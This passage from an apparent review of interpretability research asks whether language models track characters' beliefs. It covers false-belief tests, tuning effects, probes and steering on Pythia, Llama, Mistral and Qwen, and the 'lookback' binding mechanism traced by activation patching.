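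This order is only weak evidence that models work out characters' beliefs from a record of the facts, because easier tasks tend to come first whether or not harder ones depend on them. The model also never learned to name the character who first put the object away, and kept choosing the other one. In the false-belief passages, that first character is the one with the outdated belief. A model that worked out beliefs from a full record of who did what should be able to name that character.

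### Stated beliefs in Pythia

Another study found that a small Pythia model could report what someone believes very early in training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a largely automated research system in which AI agents propose hypotheses about neural networks, run experiments, check the results and revise their ideas. People set the goals and the criteria for success. For one case study, the system devised three kinds of query:

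- **World knowledge.** The model completes a factual sentence, such as "The 2026 World Cup final is held in". The right answer is New Jersey.
- **Personal belief.** The prompt first says "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles". It then continues "In reality, the final is held in", and the right answer is still New Jersey.
- **Attributed belief.** The prompt opens with the same statement about James but continues "James thinks the final is held in". The right answer is now Los Angeles.

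The name "personal belief" is confusing because these queries test whether the model sticks to a fact when the prompt mentions someone who disagrees.

The system built queries from 227 facts about subjects such as colours, geography and mathematics. It counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the competing answer. The fully trained Pythia-1B, with 1 billion weights, got 93% of the world-knowledge queries right, 79% of personal-belief queries and 83% of attributed-belief queries.

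The model's accuracy on attributed beliefs, which requires it to repeat James's opinion, was already high by training step 2,000 of 143,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Its accuracy on personal beliefs, which requires it to set James's opinion aside, developed later and more gradually.

The system then searched for attention heads responsible for each ability. It ranked heads by how strongly small changes to their weights affected the probability of the right answer, excluded those that mattered for world knowledge, and set the output of the remaining candidates to zero. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

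| Heads removed | Attributed belief | Personal belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| One head | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Three other heads | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Removing random heads made little difference, so the single head is important for reporting James's belief, and the other three preserve the factual answer. Removing the single head hurt performance more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. Since accuracy was high from early on, other parts of the network probably handled these queries at first.

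Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a "mechanism theory of belief", in which models develop separate heads for their own beliefs and for other people's. They compare the models' errors to those people make when their own knowledge distorts their judgement of what someone else thinks, or the reverse.

A simpler interpretation doesn't require the network to represent James as having a point of view. Los Angeles is the only candidate answer in the prompt, and the model has to recall New Jersey from training. The single head may help copy the answer from the prompt, while the other three suppress copying when the question calls for a fact. This would explain why, with those three removed, the model gave the answer in the prompt every time the query asked what someone thinks, and 79% of the time when it asked about reality.

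Even so, the intact Pythia-1B does more than copy. If it only copied, it would get every attributed-belief query right and every personal-belief query wrong, but it got about 80% of each type right. The words "In reality" and "James thinks" evidently change which answer it gives.

The system also used a probe to identify which kind of query the model was reading, then scaled up the output of the matching heads. On facts that the probe had not seen, this raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for adding a written hint to the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, a single head was still responsible for most of the ability to report a stated belief, but 25 heads were involved in protecting the factual answer.

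### Why Pythia passes one test and fails the other

Pythia-1B could report James's belief after about 4 billion training tokens, but Pythia-12B was still at chance on stories like Sean's after 299 billion. This is probably because James's belief is stated in the prompt, while the model has to infer Sean's from a story that mentions both locations.

The stories are also longer than the queries about James, but a task from Steele and colleagues suggests that length alone does not explain the difference. In the task, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The text ends with "Carol thinks the cup is". This is about as short as the queries about James, but the model must derive Carol's belief, and both colours are in the text. Pythia-2.8B, which got 79% of the attributed-belief queries right, failed this task by naming whichever colour came last. Its accuracy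 halved when the painter Carol saw went first.

Steele and colleagues also measured how much copying can inflate a score. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion weights scored 94% when the text contained only one colour and 28% when it contained two.

Models can learn to track stated beliefs early in training and derived beliefs late without the two findings conflicting. Repeating a belief that the text attributes to someone is close to copying, and a network with a billion weights learns it almost immediately. Inferring a belief from what someone saw takes a larger network and, in the models tested, hundreds of billions of training tokens.

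### What tuning changes on false-belief stories

Both teams that tracked OLMo 2 through pretraining also tested the model after each stage of tuning. They agree that tuning helped most on false-belief passages with an implicit cue. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to supervised and preference tuning.

Rivière and colleagues consider these passages the most diagnostic, because the final sentence doesn't mention a belief and naming the object's real location gives the wrong answer. The 13-billion model's accuracy on them rose markedly, while its accuracy with an explicit cue hardly changed. True-belief accuracy also changed little, so the model named the original location more often mainly when the character had missed the move. This suggests that it became more sensitive to whether the character saw the move, rather than more inclined to name original locations in general.

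The 32-billion-parameter model gained least on false-belief passages, where it was already right 91% of the time, and its accuracy on true-belief passages fell sharply. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the general plot of false-belief stories so well that it applies it even when the character saw everything.

They also tested 17 open models from six families, partly to see whether tuning teaches models to take another person's perspective. Developers reward replies that suit the user, much as people reward one another for cooperating in conversation, and this might also help models track beliefs. The results give this idea limited support. Instruction tuning improved overall accuracy and partly reduced the deficit on false-belief passages with an implicit cue. Reasoning training also improved overall accuracy, but it increased that deficit and reduced accuracy on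 true-belief passages.

However, the test compares the probabilities of the two locations as soon as the passage ends, so reasoning models could not write out the intermediate steps they were trained to use. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how they perform in normal use.

Heavily tuned models can also struggle with beliefs that the text states outright. The Mechanist system gave three commercial assistants a multiple-choice test that used only facts they already knew. When the questions asked about a belief that contradicted those facts, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. They answered almost every question about reality correctly. The tests differ, so these scores can't be compared with Pythia's. Without results from the base versions, we also can't tell whether tuning caused the errors.

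### The same model with and without tuning

The test in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) also provides comparisons of base and tuned models of the same size, though it was built to study how networks track beliefs internally. In a typical story from its dataset, CausalToM, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

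In the no-visibility condition, neither character knows what the other did, so the right answer about the other's container is "unknown". In the visibility condition, the story adds who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he knows that the cup holds coffee. This is not strictly a false-belief task, because characters either know what is in a container or have no idea, and nobody ends up with an outdated belief.

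The table shows average accuracy over ten runs of 100 stories. Dashes mark base versions that Prakash and colleagues did not report.

| Model | Base, no visibility | Base, visibility | Tuned, no visibility | Tuned, visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0% | 6.1% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 11.7% | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 29.3% | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% | 43.3% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
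| OLMo-2-13B | – | – | 52.2% | 36.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | – | – | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | – | – | 88.3% | 97.0% |

Comparing the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (44.6% and 29.3%) with the tuned Llama-3-70B (95.2% and 92.3%) does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the tuned model is also almost nine times as large.

Comparing base and tuned models of the same size better separates the effect of tuning from that of size, and the effect of tuning differs between model families. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by about 66 points in both conditions, while Llama-3-8B gained only five points in one condition and lost three in the other. Among the tuned Llama 3 models, the visibility score rose from 8.5% at 8 billion weights to 92.3% at 70 billion. The larger size may have been enough without tuning, but there is no result for the 70-billion base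 model to check this.

Size helped the Qwen base models. Without any tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% in the no-visibility condition, about three times the 7-billion-parameter model's score.

The prompt also puts base models at a disadvantage. It opens with six numbered rules, which explain when a character forms a belief and tell the model to answer "unknown" if the character has none. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow such rules. A model that picked at random among beer, coffee and "unknown" would be right about a third of the time, yet several base models scored far lower, and Llama-2-7B scored about 1%. Many of their answers were probably not among the three options, in which case the low scores reflect trouble following instructions more than trouble tracking beliefs.

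### Ability and ease of elicitation

A base model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the prompt doesn't bring it out. One way to tell these apart is to put a few solved examples before the test question, which shows the model what kind of answer is expected without changing its weights. Steele and colleagues did this with base versions of Qwen2.5, using examples worded differently from the test items so that the models could not pass by copying a pattern.

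On the task about Carol and the two painters, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 87% without examples, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter Carol saw went last. With four examples it again scored 87%, and the order of the painters no longer affected its accuracy. The model apparently had the ability but did not use it reliably until the examples showed it what to do.

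The same examples did not help this model on a task in which a belief differs from reality. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red, then is asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. With examples, the 3-billion-parameter model began to answer according to the order of the sentences, and its accuracy on Anna's belief fell. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model this small cannot keep track of which colour Anna believes the cup is and which it really is.

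Four examples raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight base model to about 95%, but this figure depends on the items. The 7-billion-weight model met both of the researchers' accuracy thresholds on only one of five sets of items, while the 14-billion-weight model met them on all five.

The part of the internal activity that represents the colour a character has in mind matched between the base and tuned 7-billion-parameter models, as closely as the method could measure. For simple beliefs, then, tuning seems mainly to make models use a representation they already have.

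The evidence that tuning adds new abilities looks stronger when one character thinks about another's belief. In these items, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the text ends with "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time, and the tuned version was right 94% of the time. Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed, usually by giving the true colour.

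Solved examples did not help much here. The 7-billion-parameter base model reached 11% accuracy and the 14-billion-parameter one 37%, and the larger model's answers depended on the order of the sentences. But when the prompt led them first to Ben's belief and then to Anna's view of it, both were right at least 99% of the time. So these base models can carry out each step, but they don't reliably do so without that guidance. Tuning appears to make them take the steps on their own.

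Two features of the test limit this conclusion. The prompt that worked had already broken the problem into parts, which is arguably the hardest step in working out a nested belief. The right answer also follows the words "Ben thinks the cup is" earlier in the text, so a tuned model could pass by completing a phrase it has just read. Some tuned models also do worse when the story changes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on these items but only 57% to 65% on a version where one character moves an object while another is away, because it tended to choose a location by its position in the text.

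## Can a story's facts and its characters' beliefs be read off the network's internal states?

A model that wrongly answers a question about a belief may still have the right answer in its internal activity. Researchers use probes to look for such information. The study that Andreas relies on looked for the state of the objects in a text, which is simpler than a character's mistaken belief.

### Beakers, chests and keys

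Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two transformers trained to reconstruct damaged passages of ordinary text. Each has an encoder, which turns a text into vectors, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from those vectors. The encoder can use both earlier and later words to compute each word's vector, so the vectors for "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect what someone later does to that beaker.

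Li and colleagues then trained both models further on two kinds of text. Each text in the first, Alchemy, lists what each beaker contains and then gives instructions, written by people, for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. The second consists of transcripts from TextWorld, a generator of simple text adventures. The models were still trained to predict text, either the next instruction or the next action and the game's response. The training used no labels for the state of any object.

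Many of these facts follow from the text but are not stated in it. If a chest contains only a key and the text reads "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recover such facts from the encoder's vectors at the words that name each object. In the table, "objects" is the share of objects (or pairs of objects) for which a probe got every fact right, and "situations" is the share of texts for which it got everything right.

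| What the probe reads | Alchemy: objects | Alchemy: situations | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with further training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART with further training | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 without further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| BART without further training | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| Network trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
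| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No network: assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| No network: guess the commonest state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

Andreas's figure of "up to 97%" is T5's score on objects in the adventures. Always guessing the most common state scores 82%, which makes that figure less impressive. On Alchemy, T5 beat a network with random weights by only about 11 points, and the probe recovered the full contents of the beakers in one text out of seven.

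The table also indicates that the information came mainly from general pretraining, in which a network learns to reconstruct ordinary text. Without any further training, T5 scored within three points of its best results on objects, whereas networks that had skipped pretraining did no better than the simple guesses. Getting a whole situation right depended more on the further training.

To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li and colleagues encoded two texts that began with the same beakers. The last instruction emptied the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the first text's encoding, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. Neither text emptied both beakers, but T5's next instruction after the edit was consistent with both being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited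 encodings. BART's figure rose to 58%, from 20% and 16%.

In the original results, about 15% of T5's instructions and 35% of BART's after the edit did not fit a text in which the second beaker was empty, though Andreas writes that the edited models never gave instructions to pour out a beaker that the edit had emptied. For T5, changing the vectors worked nearly as well as changing the text. When the text itself said to drain the second beaker and the vectors were not edited, 13% of T5's instructions did not fit.

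Another study of Alchemy disputes how much models use this information. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models by their predictions, not by what a probe could read, and reports results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding descriptions of the beakers' state to the training text improved a model's predictions, which suggests that training on the instructions alone had left it with an incomplete record of that state.

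### Why Andreas calls this a belief

The states that Li and colleagues recovered meet Andreas's working criterion for belief, because they share a great deal of information with past observations. The adventure games give him a better argument that these states represent beliefs. The game determines from the start whether an old key fits a certain door, but the player may not have found out yet. The probes had to label such facts "unknown", and they distinguished them from facts the player knew to be false. So the vectors reflect what someone could know from the transcript rather than the true state of the game.

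However, the player knows exactly what a reader of the transcript knows. Li and colleagues use the linguistics term "information state" for the set of situations compatible with a text so far, and Rivière and colleagues call keeping track of it "situation modelling". Only a text in which a character and the reader know different things can show whether a network tracks the character's beliefs separately.

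### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories of this kind from the BigToM collection. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. They followed each story with a statement, in this case about what the pitcher contains, and gave it two labels, one for whether an all-knowing reader would accept it and one for whether the main character would.

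| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Reader: true. Noor: true | Reader: true. Noor: false |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | Reader: false. Noor: false | Reader: false. Noor: true |

If the four cases in this design are equally common, knowing only which milk the statement names, or only whether Noor saw the swap, gives no information about Noor's label. The label depends on the combination of the two, which a linear probe cannot compute from separate signals. If the probe succeeds, the network must already have combined them.

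Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the head's activity at the last token. Many of the probes could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Most did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. However, the stories say outright that Noor "sees" or "does not see" the swap. A network could combine that phrase with the order in which the two milks appear, without any more general notion of her point of view.

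The reader's label shows only whether a statement is true in the story. The probes are therefore evidence that the network distinguishes the story's facts from what Noor could know, but not that it treats those facts as its own opinion. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the label as the model's own belief, and a recent review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), likewise takes the result as evidence that models distinguish self from other.

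The researchers next chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activity in various directions while the model answered questions. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on questions about what the protagonist believes. "Both" is the share of stories for which Mistral answered correctly in both versions.

| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
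| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the protagonist accepts the statement" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "the reader accepts the statement" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the protagonist accepts it and the reader does not" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. The direction for the protagonist's belief alone had no effect, even though it came from probes that could read that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for the facts masked the signal for the belief.

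Results were weaker for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the other model tested. The same kind of steering raised its false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered its true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories it got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

The directions also had some effect on tasks that the probes were not trained on. When Mistral had to predict the protagonist's next action, a direction from the belief task raised false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%. When it had to infer a belief from an action, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. Random directions had little effect, which supports the idea that the tasks share a representation. But developers had tuned both models to follow instructions, so none of these results show what training on prediction alone produces.

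### Size, tuning and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on twelve models. Eight were base models: Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, and Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. The other four were tuned versions of the three Llama models and one Pythia model. Their probes read the residual stream instead of individual heads.

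Probes could easily read whether the statement was true in the story. They reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia model, which is suspicious because that model can barely write a coherent paragraph. In Noor's story, the milk that is really in the pitcher is also the last kind the text mentions, so a probe may only need to detect whether the statement matches the most recent mention.

The protagonist's belief was harder to read. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on the base Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights but only about 60% on the largest Pythia model, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text. This fits the Pythia models' performance on stories like Sean's, which was never better than chance.

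Tuning raised accuracy by as much as 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 26 for the Pythia model, but hardly at all for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The Pythia gain is hard to interpret. The tuned model scored around 60%, about the same as the 12-billion-parameter base model, so before tuning it must have scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gain therefore more likely reflects an overfitted probe than a belief that tuning made readable.

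The probes for the protagonist's belief were also sensitive to wording. Bortoletto and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt:

- Ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy.
- So did a second statement taken from an unrelated story.
- Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have removed an ambiguity, but it did not help.
- Stating the protagonist's original belief, as in "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk", raised accuracy.

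The last change turns part of the problem into an asserted belief, which models handle earlier in training and at smaller sizes than derived ones. Probes for the facts stayed at about 95% or higher under every change. If the network had a settled representation of what Noor believes, ten meaningless tokens should not disrupt it, so whatever the belief probes detect is less stable than the network's record of the facts.

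Bortoletto and colleagues also compared two ways of steering. One used directions from probes on attention heads, as Zhu and colleagues did. The other used the average difference in the residual stream between stories followed by one completion and the same stories followed by its opposite. This table shows the share of stories for which each Llama 2 model answered correctly in both versions when asked about the protagonist's belief.

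| Model | No steering | Probe directions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 44% | 44% | 54% |
| 7 billion, tuned | 55% | 57% | 57% |
| 13 billion, base | 35% | 35% | 66% |
| 13 billion, tuned | 47% | 59% | 91% |
| 70 billion, base | 78% | 78% | 95% |
| 70 billion, tuned | 56% | 59% | 89% |

The 7-billion-parameter models' answers probably didn't depend on the stories. Without steering, the base model scored 44% on true-belief versions, false-belief versions and both together, and the tuned model scored 56%, 56% and 55%. We would expect such figures if one model always chose the first answer offered and the other always chose the second. If so, steering may have raised the base model's score to 54% only by changing which option it tended to choose.

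The larger models cannot have reached 90% this way, or by favouring the protagonist's original belief, because that belief is the wrong answer in every true-belief version. They must have contained information about what the protagonist knew that they did not use without steering. The paper also gives separate scores for the two versions, but these cannot all come from one steering setting. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 85% and 88%. With one setting, it would have to get at least 73% of stories right in both versions, but the paper reports 66%.

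The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model had the best score without steering, and its tuned version did considerably worse. This is evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a good deal of belief tracking on these stories. It is not conclusive, because Llama 2 came out after the stories did, and its training data, which are not public, may include them.

### Disturbing a few weights

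Researchers can also look for the weights that a network's answers depend on, rather than for a belief in its activity. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how strongly each weight affected a model's predictions on stories modelled on Kosinski's. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary web text, and replaced each of the remaining selected weights with the average value in its part of the network. They tried selecting different fractions of the weights, up to 0.005%, and reported the most damaging fraction for each model. Random changes of the same kind had no comparable effect.

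Average accuracy on Kosinski's stories fell by 8 to 23 percentage points in all six base models. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, changing about 0.003% of the weights cut accuracy from 66% to 32% on false-belief stories about misleading labels and from 48% to 20% on those about moved objects.

The individual scores are evidence against the idea that these weights store the ability to reason about beliefs. Changing the weights raised accuracy on false-belief stories with misleading labels from 87.5% to 96% in the tuned version of Llama-3-8B and from 18.5% to 54.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model's average fell mainly because it did worse on control stories, such as those in which the character has looked inside the container (41% to 17%). The change harmed the models' ability to adjust their answers to the story more than it harmed their answers about false beliefs.

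The damage also extended well beyond stories. The models became worse at repeating a text word for word, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Perplexity in the base Llama-3-8B rose from 6.14 to 7.46. Pythia-1B's perplexity changed much less when Wang and colleagues removed the single head it needed to report stated beliefs.

Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position embedding, the method most current transformers use to represent word order. It rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The sensitive weights mostly affect the components that carry the strongest signals in this comparison. Disturbing these weights makes some heads attend to the wrong tokens, such as commas. The researchers found no such weights in Jamba,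 which does not use rotary embedding, and its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

To answer questions about Noor or Sean, a model has to keep track of which words belong together and in what order, but many tasks that don't involve beliefs require the same thing. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one a member of the team gave in a press release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, which was that models use these patterns of position to form internal "beliefs".

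### Readable does not mean used

Every probing result here needs a comparison, and different comparisons rule out different mistakes. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels and got chance accuracy, which shows that the probes had not just memorised the examples. They also found that a small number of combined dimensions preserved most of the accuracy for Llama 2. Neither check shows whether a probe detects Noor's belief or some other feature of the text that correlates with it. Another check compares the trained network with an untrained one. In Alchemy, a network with random weights accounted for 65 of T5's 75 points.

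Even a genuine representation may not influence the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) measured the gap between what a model represents and what affects its output, using six Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. The tasks tested, for example, whether a model could give an answer despite distracting words or a strong prior expectation; they did not involve beliefs. For each model at each checkpoint, Xun trained probes to read the relevant variable, checked how well the model's own output reflected it, and added the probe's direction to the model's internal activity to see whether the output changed.

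The probes were nearly perfect by training step 1,000 in every model, but the models' output improved far more slowly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 12-billion-parameter model's output scored 0.52 at the first checkpoint and 0.91 at the last. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the right answer.

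This is good evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction can control a model. It is weaker evidence that the models did not use the variable at all. The probes succeeded so early at every size that they may be reading something obvious in the prompt, while the network uses a different direction to produce its answer. For the two largest models, even the biggest effect in the study would have been too small to distinguish from noise. About two of the 48 combinations should cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions deserve little weight. A repetition on two OLMo 2 models gave similar but weaker evidence.

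The experiments on beliefs also show that a direction that works well for reading a belief can work poorly for changing it. Zhu and colleagues could read the protagonist's belief from Mistral's attention heads, but pushing along the direction for that belief alone did not change the model's answers. In the base Llama 2 models, using the probes' directions did not raise the share of stories answered correctly in both versions, while using the average difference raised it by up to 31 points.

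Steering also doesn't show how a model arrives at its answer without intervention. To learn that, researchers have to trace information from the words of the story to the final token. Prakash and colleagues did this for a mechanism they call lookbacks, and Steele and colleagues did it for a slot that can hold either the believed value or the real one.

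## By what steps does a network keep a belief apart from the facts?

Prakash and colleagues traced the steps using stories such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other did. The prompt ends with the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" followed by "Answer:", and the model has to produce "beer" next.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the network first computes that the answer is the first drink in the story, and only then looks up which drink that was. A more direct method would be to search for "Bob" and "bottle" and copy the nearest drink.

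### First and second

The network gives each character, container and drink a label that records whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a "first" label, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a "second" label. The labels don't depend on the words, so if Carla had acted before Bob, her name would get the "first" label.

Prakash and colleagues took the idea from *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). Dai and colleagues gave models texts that put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then ended with "Box Z contains the". In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the vectors for the boxes lined up along one direction in their order of mention. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after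 two steps it answered "map". The steps did not always match the order exactly, and some objects came up twice or not at all. Dai and colleagues also tested texts padded with phrases such as "I will find out that", and they argue from these that the direction tracks order of mention rather than position in the text.

They found the same kind of direction in Pythia-6.9B, a base model, so networks can develop ordering labels without post-training. But the Pythia models never did better than chance on stories like Sean's, so the labels alone are not enough to track what a character believes, though they may help.

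### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues borrow three terms from programming to describe how the network uses the labels. The payload is the information that a later step will use. The address is a marker stored next to the payload, and the pointer is a copy of that marker at the later token where the payload will be used. An attention head at that token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload stored with the matching address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

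This is an ordinary use of attention. The weight that a head at token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where the head computes qₜ from the vector at t and kₛ from the vector at s, and d is the length of these two new vectors. The pointer contributes to qₜ and the address to kₛ. They don't have to be identical, as long as they produce a large product when they match.

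Answering the question about Bob takes two lookbacks:

1. While processing the story, the network copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the vector at "beer". These two labels form an address, and the payload next to them is the label "first drink".
2. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the network copies their labels to the final token, where they form a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", and an attention head brings forward the label "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
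3. "First drink" now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "beer", and this time the payload is the word. This is the answer lookback.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the steps take place in this order:

| What the vectors contain | Where | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the characters and containers | Their own words in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels, with the label of the drink | The drinks | 33–38 |
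| The label of the right drink | The final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself, which the network fetches at this stage | The final token | 52–56 |

Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce such an arrangement. A network processes a story before it reaches the question, and it can't prepare answers to every possible question. Storing addresses next to information that may matter later lets it put off most of the work until it reaches the question.

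### An answer that neither story would give

The best evidence for this account comes from a patching experiment with two stories. In the first, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is now "tea".

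The researchers ran the model on the second story, saved the vector at the final colon, and put it into a run on the first story. The result depends on what that vector contains:

- If it already contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea".
- If it identifies the drink by the names in the question, the answer should still be "coffee", because both questions are about Carla and the cup.
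- If it contains the label "first drink", the answer should be "beer", because beer is the first drink in the story that the model is now reading.

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, and the second story doesn't mention beer. So the patch can't have carried the answer over, and if it had no effect, the model would still have answered "coffee". Damage to the vector might sometimes make the model name the other drink in the story, but it is hard to see why it would do this so consistently up to layer 52 and then produce "tea" a few layers later.

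Two more experiments, each on 80 cases, tested the earlier steps. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the two story sentences and copied the vector at each drink from the reordered story to the same drink in the original. Doing this at layers 33 to 38 made the model switch its answer to the other drink, even though the word was the same and only its place in the order had changed.

In the other experiment, the researchers swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This alone had little effect, as the account predicts, because the network makes both the pointer and the address from these labels, so the two still match. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, which kept the old addresses in place, the answer switched.

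They also narrowed many of the patches to a few directions within the vector. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edited vector is

h_new = P h_donor + (I − P) h_original

so that only the part of the vector along those directions comes from the other story. These smaller patches worked about as well as replacing the whole vector in the test that produced "beer", which suggests that the label occupies a small part of the vector.

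### When one character can see the other

When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, he also knows what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the network handles this with a third lookback, in which it labels the sentence about who can see whom, copies the label to later tokens, and uses the match to retrieve information about the character being watched.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues patched activity from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which the character could not, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Patching only the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. They conclude that the lookback takes place in these middle layers,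 where changing only the pointer or only the address would leave the two mismatched.

This evidence is weaker than the "beer" result. Patching both places replaces nearly everything that could carry the difference between the stories, so it would probably work whatever the mechanism is. Any gradual transfer of information from one place to the other could also leave a gap in which neither patch alone is enough.

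The payload is also unclear. The researchers' best guess is that it is the ordering label of the character being watched, but they could not confirm this with only two characters. When they tried stories with three characters and three containers, none of the three models consistently solved the version with visibility. All three solved the version without visibility, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same binding and answer lookbacks as before.

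### How far the lookbacks extend

All three models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the experiments don't show that training on prediction alone produces the full sequence of steps. Because the researchers analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, the results describe how the models succeed but don't measure how often they do.

The restaurant stories are also a limited test of belief, because Bob's belief about the bottle is true and the network only has to recall who put what where to report it. The BigToM story about Noor's milk is a better test, because the belief and the fact can conflict. Prakash and colleagues found similar steps there at similar layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Patching the sentence that says whether the character saw the change also made the model switch between the two answers. But the directions that encode the labels were very different from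 those in the restaurant stories, so the network doesn't seem to use one shared set of labels, though it may follow the same procedure in both cases. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Ordering labels also become less reliable as the number of things to track grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine instruction-tuned models texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They designed pairs of prompts so that the word a model produced after a patch would show what the patched vector contained, much as in the test with beer and tea. In Gemma-2-2B, with a list of 20 groups, order of mention determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of answers in the middle.

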